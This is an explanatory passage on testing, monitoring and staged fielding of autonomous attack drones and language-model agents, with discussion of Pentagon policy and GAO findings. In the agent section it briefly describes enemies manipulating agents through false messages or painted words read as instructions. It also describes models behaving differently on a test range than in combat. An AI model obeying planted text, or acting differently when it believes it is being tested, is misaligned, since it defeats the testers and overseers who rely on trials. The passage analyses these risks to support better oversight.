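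The monitors that protect drones during trials can also enforce limits in service. A simple, checked program might keep the warhead from arming outside a set area or more than 20 minutes after launch. It can't check whether the vehicle in the camera image is a military truck or a bus, which matters most to civilians inside the area. Designers must also decide what the monitor does when the drone can't determine its position. If it blocks every strike, the enemy can disarm the drone by jamming satellite navigation. If it allows strikes, the area limit no longer protects anyone outside the area.

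Testing also continues after acceptance. The directive requires the services to collect data from fielded systems, check after each change that critical safety features still work, and watch for changes in the systems' surroundings that call for new trials. A team could keep a standard set of bench tests, simulated missions and a few flights for these checks, and add a test for each failure in the field. The set will gradually become weaker evidence if developers tune the software until it passes, so the team also needs some tests the developers haven't seen.

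### Graded autonomy

Porter and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed a staged introduction, called Graded Autonomy with Limited Capability Fielding, for systems "too dangerous to test live, but too difficult to simulate credibly". Developers train all the skills first, and the army then allows their use in the field one by one, starting with the least risky, as a hospital does with young doctors.

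For the attack drone, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the drone may do | Supervision | What it also records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find and report vehicles | An operator checks each report | Which vehicles it would have attacked |
| 2 | Strike a vehicle that an operator has marked | The operator can abort | Which vehicle it would have chosen itself |
| 3 | Choose a truck in a small area without civilians | The operator can veto the strike | What it would have done without a veto |
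| 4 | Choose a truck after losing its link | None during the attack | Its final images, if it can send them |

Under the directive, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon system at stage 3, so the army could gather evidence from the first two stages before asking for approval to field the third.

The recorded decisions are weaker evidence than real ones. A drone that only reports vehicles stays high, so it never captures the images from 50 metres away that might have changed its decision. The comparison with doctors is also limited, because a major software update may in effect produce a different system, whereas a young surgeon is still the same person after a hundred operations. Moving from stage 3 to stage 4 also removes the supervisor all at once, in the conditions where jamming makes mistakes more likely.

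Porter and colleagues published the idea in 2020 as part of a roadmap, without testing it. It is still more practical than the alternatives when an army can neither test nor simulate a skill, since the army would otherwise have to ban the skill or guess. It would work better if officials set the standard for each promotion in advance, because a commander who wants to reach stage 4 by next month will be tempted to judge the stage 3 records good enough.

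### War outside the tested conditions

All of these measures assume that the army will keep to the limits. Critics can argue that wars rarely allow this. Testers may have cleared the drone only for summer daylight over open farmland, but by November the front has moved into a town and the artillery is short of shells. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun will probably launch the drones anyway.

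The objection is a strong argument against treating a certificate as a guarantee, but a weaker one against finding the system's limits. A commander who knows that the drone confuses buses with trucks at dusk can at least weigh that risk against the danger to his troops. Designers can also make the most important limits hard to override in the field.

An enemy can push the drone outside its tested conditions even if the commander obeys every rule. The directive covers this only partly. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it is likely to face countermeasures substantially different from those in the original approval, but an unmodified drone that meets a new countermeasure needs only monitoring and perhaps more tests.

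Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly an enemy can find a new way to exploit a system, compared with how quickly its owner can respond. Suppose the enemy needs 14 days after each repair to find a new trick that works against a drone, and the army needs 10 days to repair the drone. The drone is then vulnerable for 10 days in every 24, or 42% of the time. If testing and approval stretch the repair to 60 days, it is vulnerable 81% of the time. A slow check therefore leads to failed missions, but a rushed one may let through a repair that endangers civilians. An army can ease this tradeoff by preparing the bench tests and the range before the first trick appears.

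### Agents built on language models

Agents built on language models pose a newer difficulty. They can plan and carry out the steps toward a written goal, using whatever tools they have. In July 2026 Just Security listed "agentic warfare" among the terms people confuse with autonomous weapons, and questioned whether the Pentagon's categories suit platforms that use AI in new ways.

The directive's testing clauses are also hard to apply to an agent that invents its own steps. They call for new tests when a change gives a weapon a new "operating state", and possibly for retesting the whole system when it can switch between states in a new way. Engineers can list the attack drone's states as searching, tracking, diving and aborting, and test all 12 possible switches between them. Nobody can write such a list for the agent. It might follow a truck to its depot or ask another drone to create a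 distraction, and testers would not have known to try either.

An enemy can also manipulate an agent that processes language, through false messages or even painted words that the agent reads as instructions. If a model can distinguish a range from a battlefield, it may behave differently on each, so trials that look realistic to people may not be realistic enough.

These problems are most serious if the agent controls the whole attack. If it only proposes a route or a search area, and fixed code checks each proposal against set limits, engineers can test and perhaps prove the fixed part separately, though they still can't say how good the proposals will be. How much control to give an agent is already a practical question. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February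 and March 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

### Fewer testers and more to test

The Pentagon has fewer people to do this work than it had in early 2025. The May 2025 memorandum that cut DOT&E's staff by nearly three-quarters also ordered the office to drop any tasks that were redundant or not required by law. This reduced the workload, but it may also create a problem. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a law, so the standards DOT&E is expected to set under it for autonomous weapons could be among the tasks dropped.

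*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared the Pentagon's testing rules with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins and linked design records, and collecting users' feedback throughout. The rules for software and for urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but the rules for the two kinds of programme that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

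According to GAO, weapons programmes are often late because they started with unrealistic plans, which testing then exposed. Programme managers often blame the problems that came up in testing. Test equipment can also cause delay, as the F-35's simulator did when it held up the end of that aircraft's operational testing. GAO also faults traditional testing for reacting to problems too late to speed up development. Its remedy is to bring testers in sooner, which takes more skilled staff at the start of a programme.

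In a November 2025 memorandum, the Pentagon's leaders called for modern test facilities but also for less oversight of testing and fewer requirements. GAO didn't assess the memorandum's effects because it came out after GAO had sent its draft to the Pentagon. Pressure to move quickly has grown since then. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for the military's drones is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The milestones she describes concern career fields, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, not testing.

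People who defend testing as the basis of trust argue that troops won't rely on a weapon they don't understand. The safety pilots who switched off DARPA's dogfighting software are some evidence for this. Porter and colleagues expect the public, the law and soldiers to hold autonomous systems to a higher standard than other weapons. They also accept that militaries will buy these systems before test methods are perfect, and urge critics to offer solutions along with their objections.

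The case for speed is weakest for software that chooses its own targets, because troops may not notice its mistakes. Pentagon oversight may not catch them either. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of the responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that AI projects, including weapons, didn't always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

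Officials can't apply special tests to AI if they don't know which weapons contain it. Porter and colleagues write that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked the Pentagon's purchasing programmes to report whether they used AI. None reported using it, although the center had counted several hundred that did.

In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. Legislators could then compare a weapon's failures in service with its results on the range.
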